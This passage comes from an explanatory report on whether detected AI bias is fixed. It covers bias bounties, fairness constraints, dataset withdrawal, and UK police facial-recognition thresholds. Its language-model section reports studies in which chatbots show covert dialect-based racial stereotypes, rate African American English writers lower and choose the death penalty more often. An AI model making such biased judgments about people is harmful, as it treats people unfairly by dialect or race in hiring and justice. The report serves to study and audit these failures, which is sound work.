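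Whether to accept more false positives in order to miss fewer cases depends on how much harm a false positive does. An unnecessary blood test does little harm compared with missing a serious illness. If the tool picks people for a fraud investigation, false positives may be the main harm, and the deployer may do better to raise the threshold.

Separate thresholds can also be illegal, because they treat two people with the same score differently on account of their group. In US hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A low impact ratio may expose an employer to a disparate-impact claim, but the Act rules out the most direct way to close the gap. The employer can still change the threshold for everyone or look for a different test. Outside hiring the rules vary, but a threshold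 based on race or sex is open to challenge wherever the law forbids decisions on those grounds.

Thresholds are also easy to move back, as British police did after raising one on a face-search tool to reduce bias.

### Patching the model where it is weak

When a model makes too many mistakes about one group, the developer can replace it for that group alone. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) describes a way to do this using a bias bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding biases, much as software companies pay people who find security holes. Twitter ran a bias bounty in 2021 with written entries and human judges. The paper's algorithm checks entries and installs the repairs automatically.

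Each entry has two parts: a rule g that picks out a group, and a model h that does better on that group than the current model f. Asking for h as well as g screens out groups for which nobody can improve the predictions, such as photographs in which something covers the face. Let μ be the group's share of the population, and let Δ be the drop in the group's average error when h replaces f. The algorithm accepts the entry if

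μ × Δ ≥ ε

where ε is the smallest improvement the developer will pay for. From then on, h makes the predictions for everyone in the group and f makes them for everyone else.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, and h cuts the group's error from 30% to 20%. Predictions for everyone else stay the same, so total error falls by 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. If ε is 0.01, the entry just qualifies.

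This rule also limits the number of repairs, because each accepted entry lowers total error by at least ε. If the error measure, or loss, runs from 0 to 1, total error can fall by at most 1, so the algorithm can accept at most 1/ε entries, or 100 in this example. If the model starts with an error of 0.25, the algorithm can accept at most 25. A developer that pays in proportion to the improvement can therefore cap its total payments in advance.

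When acceptable entries stop coming, either the model is close to the best anyone could build from the available data, or nobody has found its remaining weaknesses. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) therefore overstates the method when it describes it as guaranteed to reach the best possible model.

Groups overlap, so a later repair could undo an earlier one. For example, the algorithm might first accept a better model for women, and then a model for people over 60 that makes fewer mistakes about older men but more about older women. Globus-Harris and colleagues prevent this by letting the repaired model send members of an earlier group back to a previous version that served them better. Each group therefore keeps its improvement, apart from small statistical errors.

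An entry could also score well by chance. The algorithm therefore measures μ and Δ on held-out records, and entrants learn only whether their entry was accepted, which limits how far they can tailor entries to those records. To allow for sampling error, the algorithm accepts entries that score slightly below ε, which raises the guaranteed maximum to 2/ε.

The formal guarantee requires about 690 million held-out records for 1,000 entries, an ε of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, according to the paper's formula. More advanced techniques mentioned in the paper would cut that by a factor of ten. These are worst-case figures, and a much smaller set would probably catch most bad entries, but few hospitals or employers could claim the formal guarantee.

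The method can't help people who are missing from the data, or groups whose outcomes depend on something that nobody recorded. If a group's error stays high after many attempts to reduce it, the developer probably needs new training data. The method also doesn't test whether the label is the right thing to predict. Optum's model already predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a bounty that measured errors in predicted cost would have missed the main problem. If g selects people by race or sex, the patched model applies different rules to different groups, which raises the same legal difficulty as separate thresholds.

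So far, Globus-Harris and colleagues have tested the approach on census data and in an undergraduate class at the University of Pennsylvania. For it to work in practice, a company would also have to want the repairs, and *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* reports the complaint that companies have little incentive to use what bounty hunters find.

### Retraining with a fairness constraint

A developer that can afford to retrain the whole model can make fairness part of the training. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average error. Constrained training looks only among models that keep the gap between groups within a limit:

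minimise error(f), subject to |r_X(f) − r_Y(f)| ≤ δ

Here r_X and r_Y are the two groups' values of the rate the developer wants to equalise, such as the selection rate, and δ is the largest gap the developer will accept. The developer can also adjust the model's outputs without changing its training, which is known as post-processing.

Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, tried both methods on the formula that adjusts Medicare payments for the expected cost of people's care. In data on 4.4 million beneficiaries, both methods met the researchers' targets for fair spending on minority racial and ethnic groups, and the formula fitted the data about as well overall as before. The test used existing records and did not change actual payments.

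If the training data represent the population well, equalising error rates across groups generally makes a model less accurate overall, as Globus-Harris and colleagues note. If past discrimination has distorted the data, a fairness constraint can undo some of the distortion and even improve accuracy.

A model can also satisfy a constraint on the gap by doing worse for the better-off group, which is called levelling down. In the last row of the clinic's table, raising X's threshold to 8 closes the gap because the clinic now misses 40 ill patients in each group. But 20 more ill people in X go without follow-up, and no ill person in Y benefits. In a re-audit that measured only the gap in missed cases, this change would score as well as lowering Y's threshold, which finds 20 more ill patients.

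A fix can take something from the better-off group without levelling down, if the worse-off group gains from it. The care programme had limited places, so when a healthier white patient lost one in the simulation, a sicker Black patient gained it.

Developers can avoid levelling down by using minimax fairness, which aims for the lowest possible error rate in the worst-off group. Suppose no model can achieve an error rate below 10% for group X or 20% for group Y. Equalising the rates would mean raising X's to 20%, while minimax fairness allows it to stay at 10%. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that no group does worse under a minimax solution than under any solution with equal errors. But the ten-point gap remains, so a company whose auditor reports only gaps or ratios may find it easier to level down. Publishing each group's error rates before and after a fix would expose levelling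 down.

### Further training for language models

Developers usually adjust chatbots after the initial training using human preferences. People compare answers and choose the better one. The developer can then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This discourages openly racist answers, which people readily reject.

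In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training also removes prejudice that a model never states openly. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English or Standardized American English and asked what the writers were like, without mentioning race. In one pair of texts about bad dreams, the first writer says "they be feelin too real" and the second says "they feel too real".

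The strongest stereotypes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced about African Americans were all positive when the researchers asked about them directly, but all negative when the models were given only text in African American English. The models in the study also matched writers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, and in a hypothetical murder case they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

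*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. GPT-3.5 showed weaker and more favourable stereotypes when asked about race openly, but the covert stereotypes triggered by dialect had not improved. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. It shows that an audit that only asks a model about race directly could record a large improvement while the model's responses are still biased by dialect.

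Preference training has little relevant data for correcting covert racism. Developers filter and penalise open racism, but according to the same paper they had no measures against the covert kind. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on texts in the dialect and often scored them lower than equivalent texts in mainstream English. Further training with such a reward model could reinforce the prejudice.

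Newer models also show dialect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-series model on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. They tended to rate the tweets in African American English lower on positive traits and higher on negative ones, and the gap grew when they rated the two tweets side by side. This matters for hiring, where tools often rank candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant ranking penalty for names in hiring, but names and dialect are different cues. All three models date from 2024, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 behave.

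Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had earlier found that models describe African Americans favorably when asked about them directly. The results may differ because preference training made the models' answers more careful when a prompt names a racial group, but not when it names a dialect.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to correct the bias. They trained a model to give both versions of each tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, this narrowed the gap on several traits, including sophistication, when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when the model compared tweets side by side. Instructing the models to be fair also often helped, but the effect varied with the wording and from run to run. A developer that re-audited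 its model only on single texts could therefore announce a fix that fails when the model is used to rank people.

### Why a fix can stop working

Passing a re-audit shows that a correction works for the model version and people tested, but not necessarily for others. The 84% reduction in the Optum experiment was measured in commercially insured patients. Patients on Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes, may face different barriers to care, so the same index could work better or worse for them. Katherine Baicker, a health economist, similarly warned the Senate Finance Committee that a tool that works well in a small, homogeneous group of patients may have very different effects elsewhere.

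Limiting a model's gap between groups on the training data doesn't guarantee that the gap will stay within that limit among the people who later apply. Pymetrics may be an example of this. It constrained its models during training to avoid adverse impact, but some of its live positions showed adverse impact anyway.

Updates can also break a fix. If a new version of the clinic's tool lowers every score in group Y by one point, a threshold of 5 will miss more people in that group than before. Or suppose the patch for one group has an error of 20%, and the vendor releases a new main model with an error of 15% on that group. If the patch stays in place, those people get worse predictions than they would without it. The vendor therefore has to recheck every threshold and patch whenever it changes the main model.

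A deployed system sometimes changes the people it scores. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that this feedback can amplify bias and the true outcomes may be known late or never. In the care-management case, it took a year of medical records to see whether a patient had been ill enough to need help, so re-auditing the new label in live use would take at least that long.

Mark Sendak, who helps run AI systems at Duke University's hospitals, described a way to catch such failures in his written answers to the committee. A hospital should first test a tool on its own past records, then run a "silent trial", in which the tool scores current patients but doctors don't use the scores. It should keep monitoring the tool once it is in use. A hospital could test a corrected model the same way before switching to it. But Sendak testified that most US health-care organisations lack the money, staff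 and technical infrastructure for such safeguards.

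## Does revising the dataset remove the bias?

When a model works badly for one group, its developer may change the training data, as Microsoft and IBM did after Gender Shades. A dataset's owner can add examples of under-represented people, remove or relabel harmful examples, or withdraw the dataset. Revising the data does not change a model that is already in use, because training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, and the model then runs without the data. Someone has to retrain it on the revised data, and the deployer has to install the new version.

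Adding examples changes what training rewards, because each group counts towards the average error in proportion to its share of the data:

average error = w_X × E_X + w_Y × E_Y

The average error weights each group's error rate by its share of the examples. Suppose group X supplies 90% of the examples and group Y the other 10%, and an adjustment to the model would lower X's error by one percentage point but raise Y's by five. The average error would fall by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points, so training favours the adjustment. If each group supplied half the examples, the average would rise by 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 points, and training would avoid it.

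Removing a category is more direct than relabelling images or withdrawing the dataset. An image classifier can only give the labels it was trained on, so if its developer deletes a slur from the list and retrains it, the classifier can't apply that slur to anyone. Relabelling keeps the image but changes the label the classifier is trained to give it. Withdrawing a dataset can only affect future training, and only if developers don't already have a copy.

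### ImageNet's categories of people

ImageNet is a collection of about 14.2 million labelled images that did much to start the current era of deep learning. Its creators took their labels from WordNet, a database of English nouns, searched the web for matching images, and paid crowd workers to check them. They left out nouns marked as offensive in WordNet, but many slurs were not marked.

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), whose authors included some of ImageNet's creators, reviewed the dataset's 2,832 categories of people. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 categories, with 600,040 images, as offensive or, like labels for religion and sexual orientation, too sensitive to use. Crowd workers then rated how easily they could picture the other 1,239, and only 158 scored high enough to keep. Categories that are hard to picture can teach a model stereotypes. A photograph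 can't show that someone is Bahamian, for example, but image searches for the word return people in traditional costume, and a model trained on those images learns the stereotype.

ImageNet (2021) announced in March that it had removed 2,702 of its categories of people, about 95%. But it didn't change the 1,000 categories used in its annual competition, which are what most researchers mean by "ImageNet". Only three of those describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. A model trained on the 1,000 categories had never learned the slurs as labels, so its developer had nothing to fix in response to the revision. Models trained on the full dataset could have benefited, but the announcement doesn't report that anyone retrained one.

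Other datasets with the same labels needed their own revisions. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, found at least 315 of the 1,593 flagged categories in Tencent-ML-Images, which also took its labels from WordNet.

### Tiny Images and the afterlife of withdrawn datasets

Prabhu and Birhane's external audit also covered 80 Million Tiny Images, another dataset with WordNet labels. VentureBeat reported that nearly 2,000 of its images were labelled with the same racial slur. Other labels included "child molester". After the press covered the audit, the dataset's creators at MIT and New York University took it offline, apologised, and asked other researchers to delete their copies. They ruled out cleaning it by hand because the images were too numerous and too small for inspectors to be sure of finding everything offensive (The Next Web, *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches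 AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs*, 2020).

Few audits have had such a fast and complete response from a dataset's owners. But the withdrawal did not change models already trained on the images, and the auditors came to doubt the approach. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), which they wrote with a colleague, argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards because it does little to fix the underlying problems. It also makes the data harder for other auditors to study.

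The best evidence on what happens after a dataset is withdrawn comes from *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021), which analysed 946 papers that cited three datasets of faces and people, or datasets and models derived from them. Two of the three had gone offline in 2019: Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs, and DukeMTMC, a set of video recorded on Duke University's campus. Critics of these two objected mainly to surveillance and the lack of consent, not to unequal error rates, but a biased dataset can spread in the same ways.

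| What remained after withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the original | On two public sites | None found |
| Derived datasets containing original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in papers from 2020, in a 20% sample | 54 | 73 |

Scaling up the sample gives roughly 270 and 365 uses in a single year. The researchers regard their counts as lower bounds because they could not find every derived dataset. Their earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, reported at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its removal.

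Trained models are the hardest problem for anyone trying to remove a bias. A developer who downloads one gets most of what a model can learn from the dataset without handling any images. Microsoft had licensed MS-Celeb-1M for non-commercial research only, yet 18 repositories offered models trained on it under licences that allow commercial use. Peng and colleagues could not count how many products contained such models.

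The owners also gave users little reason to stop. Roberts (2019) wrote in *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy* that Microsoft's dataset "quietly disappeared", and the company told a reporter that the research challenge was over. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised, but not through an official channel. Peng and colleagues recommend that owners state plainly, wherever copies remain, that a dataset has been withdrawn, and that licences specify whether they cover trained models. They also recommend that conferences ask authors to check whether their data has been withdrawn.

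### Does balanced training data close the gap?

Face recognition is usually less accurate for women than for men, and training sets usually contain more men. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, tested whether this imbalance explains the accuracy gap. They trained 42 models, using two datasets, three training methods and seven mixes of men and women. The results below are for one dataset and one method, tested on photographs of white people. They show the share of matching pairs each model accepted when its threshold was set to accept one in 100,000 non-matching pairs. The five training sets used for these results were the same size.

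| Women's share of training data | Men matched | Women matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.1% | 81.5% | 14.6 points |
| 25% | 95.2% | 86.3% | 8.9 points |
| 50% | 94.5% | 88.7% | 5.8 points |
| 75% | 93.1% | 89.4% | 3.7 points |
| 100% | 76.9% | 90.5% | −13.7 points |

Adding women to the training data clearly helped, but a gap of almost six points remained when women and men were equally represented. Raising the share of women from 50% to 75% narrowed the gap further, mostly because men lost 1.4 points, while women gained 0.7. The best mix also varied with the dataset and training method. In some runs, women did better when the training data included some men than when it included only women.

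Equal racial shares in the training data also don't seem to be the fairest choice by default. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Gwilliam, Hegde et al., 2021) compared 89 racial mixes, each with 5,000 people and 18 images per person. A mix with 30% African faces and 23.3% from each of the dataset's other three racial categories gave more equal accuracy than a mix with 25% from each, and average accuracy stayed at about 75%. The most equal accuracy came from training on 25% African and 75% Asian faces, with no Caucasian or Indian faces. That is probably not a mix to copy, since the best of 89 may have ranked first partly by luck, and an average of 75% is too low for a commercial product.

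A group can even do well when the training data leaves it out. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) trained models to find faces in photographs, leaving one ethnic group out of the training data at a time. The model trained without Asian faces still found 92.0% of them, a higher share than for any other group. Black faces were the hardest to find even when the training data included them, and leaving them out widened the differences between groups, raising the standard deviation of their detection rates from 0.024 to 0.033. So representation mattered for Black faces, but it didn't account for the whole gap. One person labelled everyone's ethnicity by eye, so small differences may be unreliable.

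The same study includes a case of levelling down. When Moussi and colleagues removed all the women from the training data, the spread between the sexes fell from 0.015 to 0.007. The model had been slightly better at finding women, but the share of women it found dropped from 76.0% to 74.5%, while it barely improved at finding men.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why a dataset with equal numbers from each group can still produce unequal errors. When two groups share a model, data from either group can improve it for both, but the same imprecision in the model can raise one group's error more than the other's if their members differ in the features it uses. For example, if a model is unreliable in dim light, that will cause more errors for whichever group appears more often in dim photographs.

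Rebalancing the dataset sometimes reduces bias. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) examines models that predict where people will go next. The models were more accurate for white and Hispanic users than for Black and Asian users, and choosing training examples with fairness in mind reduced the disparity. The researchers had to estimate users' race or ethnicity, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The largest experiment suggests that the effect of revising the dataset depends on the kind of bias. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text and serves as a component of many other systems. They measured the models' tendency to guess "man" over "woman" when an image gave no evidence of either, and the link the models made between gender and occupation. Balanced data reduced both biases. Using it in only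 the last 10% of training was enough to reduce the first, so a developer could correct an existing model with a short round of further training. The link with occupations faded only in proportion to the time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last, so removing it from a finished model takes much more training.

The researchers also tried breaking the links between gender and related objects, such as computers and briefcases. This reduced the first bias but worsened the second, probably because the balancing method could not meet so many constraints at once. Balancing tended to improve image classification and harm image search, although better data filtering and a newer model design seemed to offset the harm. The researchers concluded that balanced data helps but is not enough to make systems built on such a model behave fairly.

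More data can't remove the bias when the labels measure the wrong thing. Optum's care-management model predicted costs instead of illness, so extra records of Black patients would have helped it predict their lower costs more precisely.

### Better test data, and who pays for it

Revising a test set doesn't change a model either, but it can expose a gap that an older test missed. Labeled Faces in the Wild, the third dataset that Peng and colleagues studied, became a standard test on which the best systems scored 99.9%. Companies submitted 41 of the 49 results added to its website after 2016. The site added a disclaimer only in 2019, stating that the test included too few people from many groups and should not be used to judge commercial products.

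Sony AI built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) as a replacement for tests of this kind. Its purpose is to evaluate models, according to Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025). The team collected 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, 2025). Participants gave informed consent and reported their own pronouns and ancestry. Their median pay was 12 times the local minimum wage, and they can withdraw their images at any time without losing it. The team painted over bystanders and number plates.

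Buying the images cost nearly $308,500, and checks, legal work and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. Together that is roughly $74 for each image in the final set, not counting staff time. Good pay also attracted fraud. The team removed 3,848 images because the people who sent them might not have been the people pictured, and estimated from a sample that about 3.5% of the remaining participants were suspect.

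The researchers used FHIBE to test existing models on eight tasks, such as finding faces and checking whether two photographs show the same person. Models tended to do best on younger people and those with lighter skin or Asian ancestry, and worst on older people and those with darker skin or African ancestry, though the pattern varied between models. CLIP gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she". Another model, BLIP-2, sometimes answered questions about people's occupations with stereotypes such as "drug dealer".

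Detailed labels also helped explain some of the gaps. Three face-matching models were less accurate for women, which the researchers traced to women's more varied hairstyles. One face-finding model did worse on men, partly because it was less accurate on bald people. In tests of finding whole people, models did better on darker skin with FHIBE but better on lighter skin with an older benchmark, FACET. For one model, the difference by skin tone disappeared in images where most of the body was visible. Collecting more images of people with the disadvantaged skin tone, in response to either benchmark, would therefore have addressed the wrong cause.

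FHIBE probably understates how badly models do in ordinary use, because its subjects tend to stand near the camera and in the centre of the picture, and models often scored better on it than on images taken from the web. Xiang and colleagues report biases they detected with the benchmark, but name no developer that changed a model because of these results. Their paper came out with the benchmark in November 2025, so it could not have recorded later fixes.

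Collecting more data on minorities also reduces the privacy of the people the fix is supposed to help. Xiang and colleagues warn of "hypervisibility", the extra exposure that marginalised groups already face, and suggest that a developer whose model makes errors because of hairstyles should make it robust to hairstyles instead of gathering more faces from one group. Yang and colleagues faced a similar problem when they labelled the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in ImageNet, and decided that publishing those labels would be unethical.

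Most people in large image datasets never agreed to be there. Prabhu and Birhane list six datasets, including ImageNet, that contain no consensual images. Using reverse image search, they could identify people in ImageNet's swimwear and underwear categories, most of them women, including teachers and doctors. A Creative Commons licence doesn't solve this, because it covers copyright, not privacy. A company that gathers more photographs of Black women may reduce its system's errors on them, but if it publishes the photographs, it may be unable to withdraw them.

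## How often is detected bias fixed, and why does it often persist?

No one knows what share of detected bias gets fixed, because companies rarely publish their internal audits. The closest thing to a rate comes from Xiao and colleagues, who classified the responses to 1,060 AI incidents. They used every complete entry submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run public collection of AI controversies.

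| Kind of response | Share of incidents | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 54% | Statements by those responsible (51%), public outcry (9%) |
| Attribution of responsibility | 47% | Investigations (34%), legal action (17%) |
| Remedy | 25% | Removal of content or product recall (11%), fines and other penalties (11%), compensation (6%) |
| Reform | 20% | Changes to the system's design (11%), changes to law or policy (7%), withdrawal (4%) |

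An incident can count in several rows. "Acknowledgement" covers denials and public complaints as well as apologies. The responses most likely to remove a bias are a redesign or a withdrawal, and together they followed at most 15% of incidents. The researchers also read the entries themselves and judged that 671 incidents (63%) had led to some action beyond statements, but this looser count included investigations and staff changes.

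These percentages don't carry over directly to bias audits. Many of the incidents involve deepfakes, copyright or car crashes rather than bias. The entries come mainly from news reports, which favour high-profile cases and so probably make responses look more common than they are. News reports also miss the changes that companies make quietly, which makes responses look rarer. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, did most of the coding, and its answers about which actions had occurred were 87% accurate when checked against human coders in a sample of 200 incidents. That is accurate enough to show that statements are far more common than redesigns, but not to tell whether withdrawals followed 4% of incidents or 7%.

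Two studies from 2024 looked at narrower groups of cases. Johnson and colleagues, whose work Xiao and colleagues cite, analysed algorithms that organisations had abandoned after a public backlash. Because the sample includes only abandoned algorithms, it can show what leads up to abandonment but not how often it happens. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, and examples from journalists, regulators, law firms and others. They found that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted, and they describe effects such as redesigns, recalls and bans as fairly uncommon. Their academic search covered computing conferences but not general journals such as *Science*, which published the Optum study, so it may have missed some of the most influential audits.

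The rate at which detected bias gets fixed is probably low, though nobody knows how low. The reasons it persists are easier to study. In the best-documented case, British police reduced a bias in their face-search software, then brought it back a month later.

### The UK Police National Database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in police custody. Police search it about 25,000 times a month, using a picture of an unknown person from CCTV, a phone or social media, according to the *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system from the UK's interior ministry, the Home Office. Software from Cognitec scores how closely the picture resembles each stored photograph and returns those above a decision threshold. Police call this retrospective facial recognition because the pictures come from past events.

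The Home Office updated the police facial recognition algorithm in 2021. Its tests the next year showed seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men and uneven performance between racial groups. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes the police response, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, had found the software more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council then ordered a higher threshold for suggesting matches.

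The change significantly reduced the effect of the bias, according to the council's own documents. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave them little of use. The council reversed the change the following month.

The Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's test results in December 2025. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes tests using photographs of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups. Researchers ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs were in the test database, to see how often the software found the right person. They ran another 3,914 for volunteers whose photographs were not in it, so any match was a false positive.

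| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, white people | False positives, Asian people | False positives, Black people | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

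At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. The exact ratios are unreliable because the 0.04% rate for white volunteers represents about one false match, but chance would almost never produce gaps this wide. At 0.85, the gaps were too small to be statistically significant. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false positives but created a gap in correct matches. The software found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people.

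A false match puts at risk someone whose photograph is in the database, who may become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the picture. The laboratory estimated who would come up as the top false match if the people in the pictures followed the pattern of police arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of those false matches, although they account for only about 1% of arrests in the groups studied. (The test database had equal numbers from each group, unlike the real one, so the true figure could differ a good deal.)

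The laboratory lost only 1.6 percentage points of correct matches when it raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, whereas the police lost three quarters of their possible matches when they raised theirs. Picture quality probably explains part of the difference. The volunteers' photographs were sharp and mostly well framed, while police often search with blurred stills, which tend to score lower even against the right person. But some of the matches the police lost were surely wrong ones, which the higher threshold was meant to remove. The figures that Wilding and Boffey report don't show how many of the lost matches were correct, so we can't tell from them whether the forces had a good case.

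The harms also fell on different people. Forces noticed at once that they had fewer leads. People who come under suspicion because of a false match may never learn why, and they are not represented on the police chiefs' council. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office says the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting, and the laboratory found that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. If police use a threshold in that range, at least 5.5% of comparable searches for Black people who aren't in the database would return a false match. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company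 that sells face-comparison software, cites an official figure that 74% of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. That is far above the 14% under the stricter threshold, so the police have probably not gone back to that threshold.

The Home Office defends the software by saying that people make all the decisions. A trained operator and then an investigating officer review each possible match, and both must look for other evidence before acting. After the tests, police reissued the guidance on these checks, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, for an inspection.

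The inspectors' report, published in November 2026, weakens that defence. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s coverage, some investigators didn't know that a match is a lead, not evidence. Some acted on possible matches without making enough further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

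Outside bodies could do little about the bias because they didn't know about it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, learned of it only about a week before the results came out. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and asked for urgent clarity. In spring 2025, months after police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings, the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to run a search before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025).

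The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. It expected to test the algorithm in operation in early 2026 and bring it into service later that year, but as of November it was unclear whether any force was using it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of laboratory tests reports that at some settings the replacement is highly accurate and shows no significant variation between demographic groups. This doesn't guarantee fairness in use, because police could choose other settings. The old algorithm also has a setting, 0.85, with no significant gap in false positives, and police gave up a stricter threshold because they wanted more leads. The Home Office says it will monitor fairness in use, and that police can consider later changes to the settings as a matter of operational policy.

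Switching suppliers does not guarantee a fix either. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that gaps between demographic groups persist in the US government's latest tests of face-recognition products.

### A pause in Essex

Essex Police stopped using its live facial recognition cameras after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, as the ICO's *why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirmed in March. The cameras, mounted on marked vans, compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist.

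Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes the two studies that provided the evidence. For the first, which the force commissioned, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past the cameras in Chelmsford. The system identified about half of those who were on the watchlist. It was more likely to identify men than women, and significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others. It misidentified six people, four of whom were Black, although Black participants made up about a quarter of the sample. If race made no difference, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. This suggests that race affected misidentification, but six cases are very few.

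The second study, by the National Physical Laboratory, tested the same technology. Black men were the most likely to be correctly matched and white men the least, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The first study found a statistically significant difference in the same direction.

The bias found in Essex differs from that in the national database, where the worry is false matches. The clearest finding in Essex was that the system was better at recognising Black people who were on the watchlist, so white people on the watchlist were more likely to go unnoticed. A force could close that gap by making the system worse at finding Black people on the watchlist, but it would do more good by making the system better at finding everyone else on it.

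Essex Police said that it had worked with the supplier to review the results and "seek to update the software". It then sought a further academic assessment, revised its policies and procedures, and said it was ready to use the cameras again. But the force didn't say what, if anything, had changed in the software, and it gave no new measurement of the gap. The ICO said in March that it was still working with the force to make sure the risks were addressed. Essex deserves credit for stopping while it was in doubt, but outsiders can't tell whether the bias has shrunk without a published re-audit.

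Pausing was probably easier for Essex than it would have been for users of the national database. A single force controls its own vans and can manage without them for a while. All 43 forces in England and Wales and several other agencies have access to the database, so a change to its threshold affects investigations across the country.

### When both sides have a valid measure

In the database case, police chiefs accepted the finding and gave up the fix because of its cost. Other organisations dispute the finding itself, and sometimes they have a point. In the dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending tool, ProPublica could be right about false positives and the developer right about calibration, because the error rates are tied together:

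FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool doesn't flag.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both groups. A flag then means the same thing whichever group a person belongs to, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But suppose that 50% of group A reoffend and only 30% of group B:

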